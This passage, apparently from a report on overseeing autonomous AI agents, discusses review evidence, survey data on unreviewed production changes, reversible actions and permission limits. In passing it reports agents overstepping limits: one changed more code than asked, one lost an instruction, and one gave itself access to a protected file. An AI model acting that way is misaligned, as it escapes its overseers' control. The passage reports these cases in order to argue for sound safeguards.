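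Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents' software should provide its own evidence, such as screenshots or a short replay. A picture of a shopping cart with two items is harder to misread than a log that lists three. Such evidence would not help with an estimated ticket price unless the user knew that the price was an estimate, so people also need the list of assumptions.

### Companies and changes that nobody reviews

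VentureBeat, a technology news site, similarly asks companies whether they trust agents enough to let them change live systems after automatic tests alone, with no human review. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that companies using autonomous agents have become sharply more cautious.

| Companies using autonomous agents | July 2026 | August 2026 |
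| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow some changes without review, or are preparing to within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The August figure of 56% combines the 32% of companies that already allow such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that are still preparing to allow them. It does not measure how many companies let agents act without restrictions.

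The survey is also a weak measure of change. The 140 people who answered in August were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and they were not the same people who had answered in July. A larger share had the final say over buying AI (53%, up from 44%), but that doesn't explain the fall, because support for unreviewed changes also dropped among these buyers, from 88% to 61%. Few companies change how they release software in a single month, so the two surveys may have reached different kinds of company. Plumb says the data do not establish a cause.

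A better reason for caution is that, in the same survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test agents and other language-model features before release said that at least one had passed the tests in the previous year and then caused a failure that customers saw. A company that relies on tests alone should therefore expect some faults to get through. The figure doesn't show how often tests miss faults, since a company with hundreds of features is counted even if only one of them failed.

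### Fewer checks and actions that people can undo

Keeping human review, as some companies do, can be compatible with removing permission requests, as Anthropic does. Review before a change goes live happens once per change, while permission requests can appear dozens of times as the agent works on it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions together, after the agent has finished a logical unit of work, and keeping individual approvals for decisions that need human judgement. The unit has to be small enough to read, unlike many of the batches in GitHub's rewrite.

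Some checks become unnecessary if people can undo the action. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey found that an agent had changed more code than it should have. The participant listed every change, discarded them all with a single command and redid the small fix by hand. The participant found this annoying but rated it as only slightly serious, and was willing to delegate again. An email assistant could label messages for deletion and leave them in place for a week, and an agent that writes to clients could save drafts instead of sending them. This protects people even when they aren't paying attention, as long as they eventually review what the agent did.

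Actions that nobody can undo need to be restricted by limits the agent can't change. In the survey, the most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the measures proposed by people who had experienced a failure. This is quick and often worth doing, but an agent can lose even a clear instruction, as Yue's did. If its permissions let it read email but not delete it, it can't delete messages even after losing the instruction. The agent must also be unable to change those permissions, since in one scenario an agent gave itself access to a protected file.

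For the people who do the remaining reviews, Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice doing the work without AI. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do to test baggage screeners. A company would then know how many bad actions its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from their approval rate, and could give someone a rest when the number falls. But managers could also use these figures to rank their staff, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.
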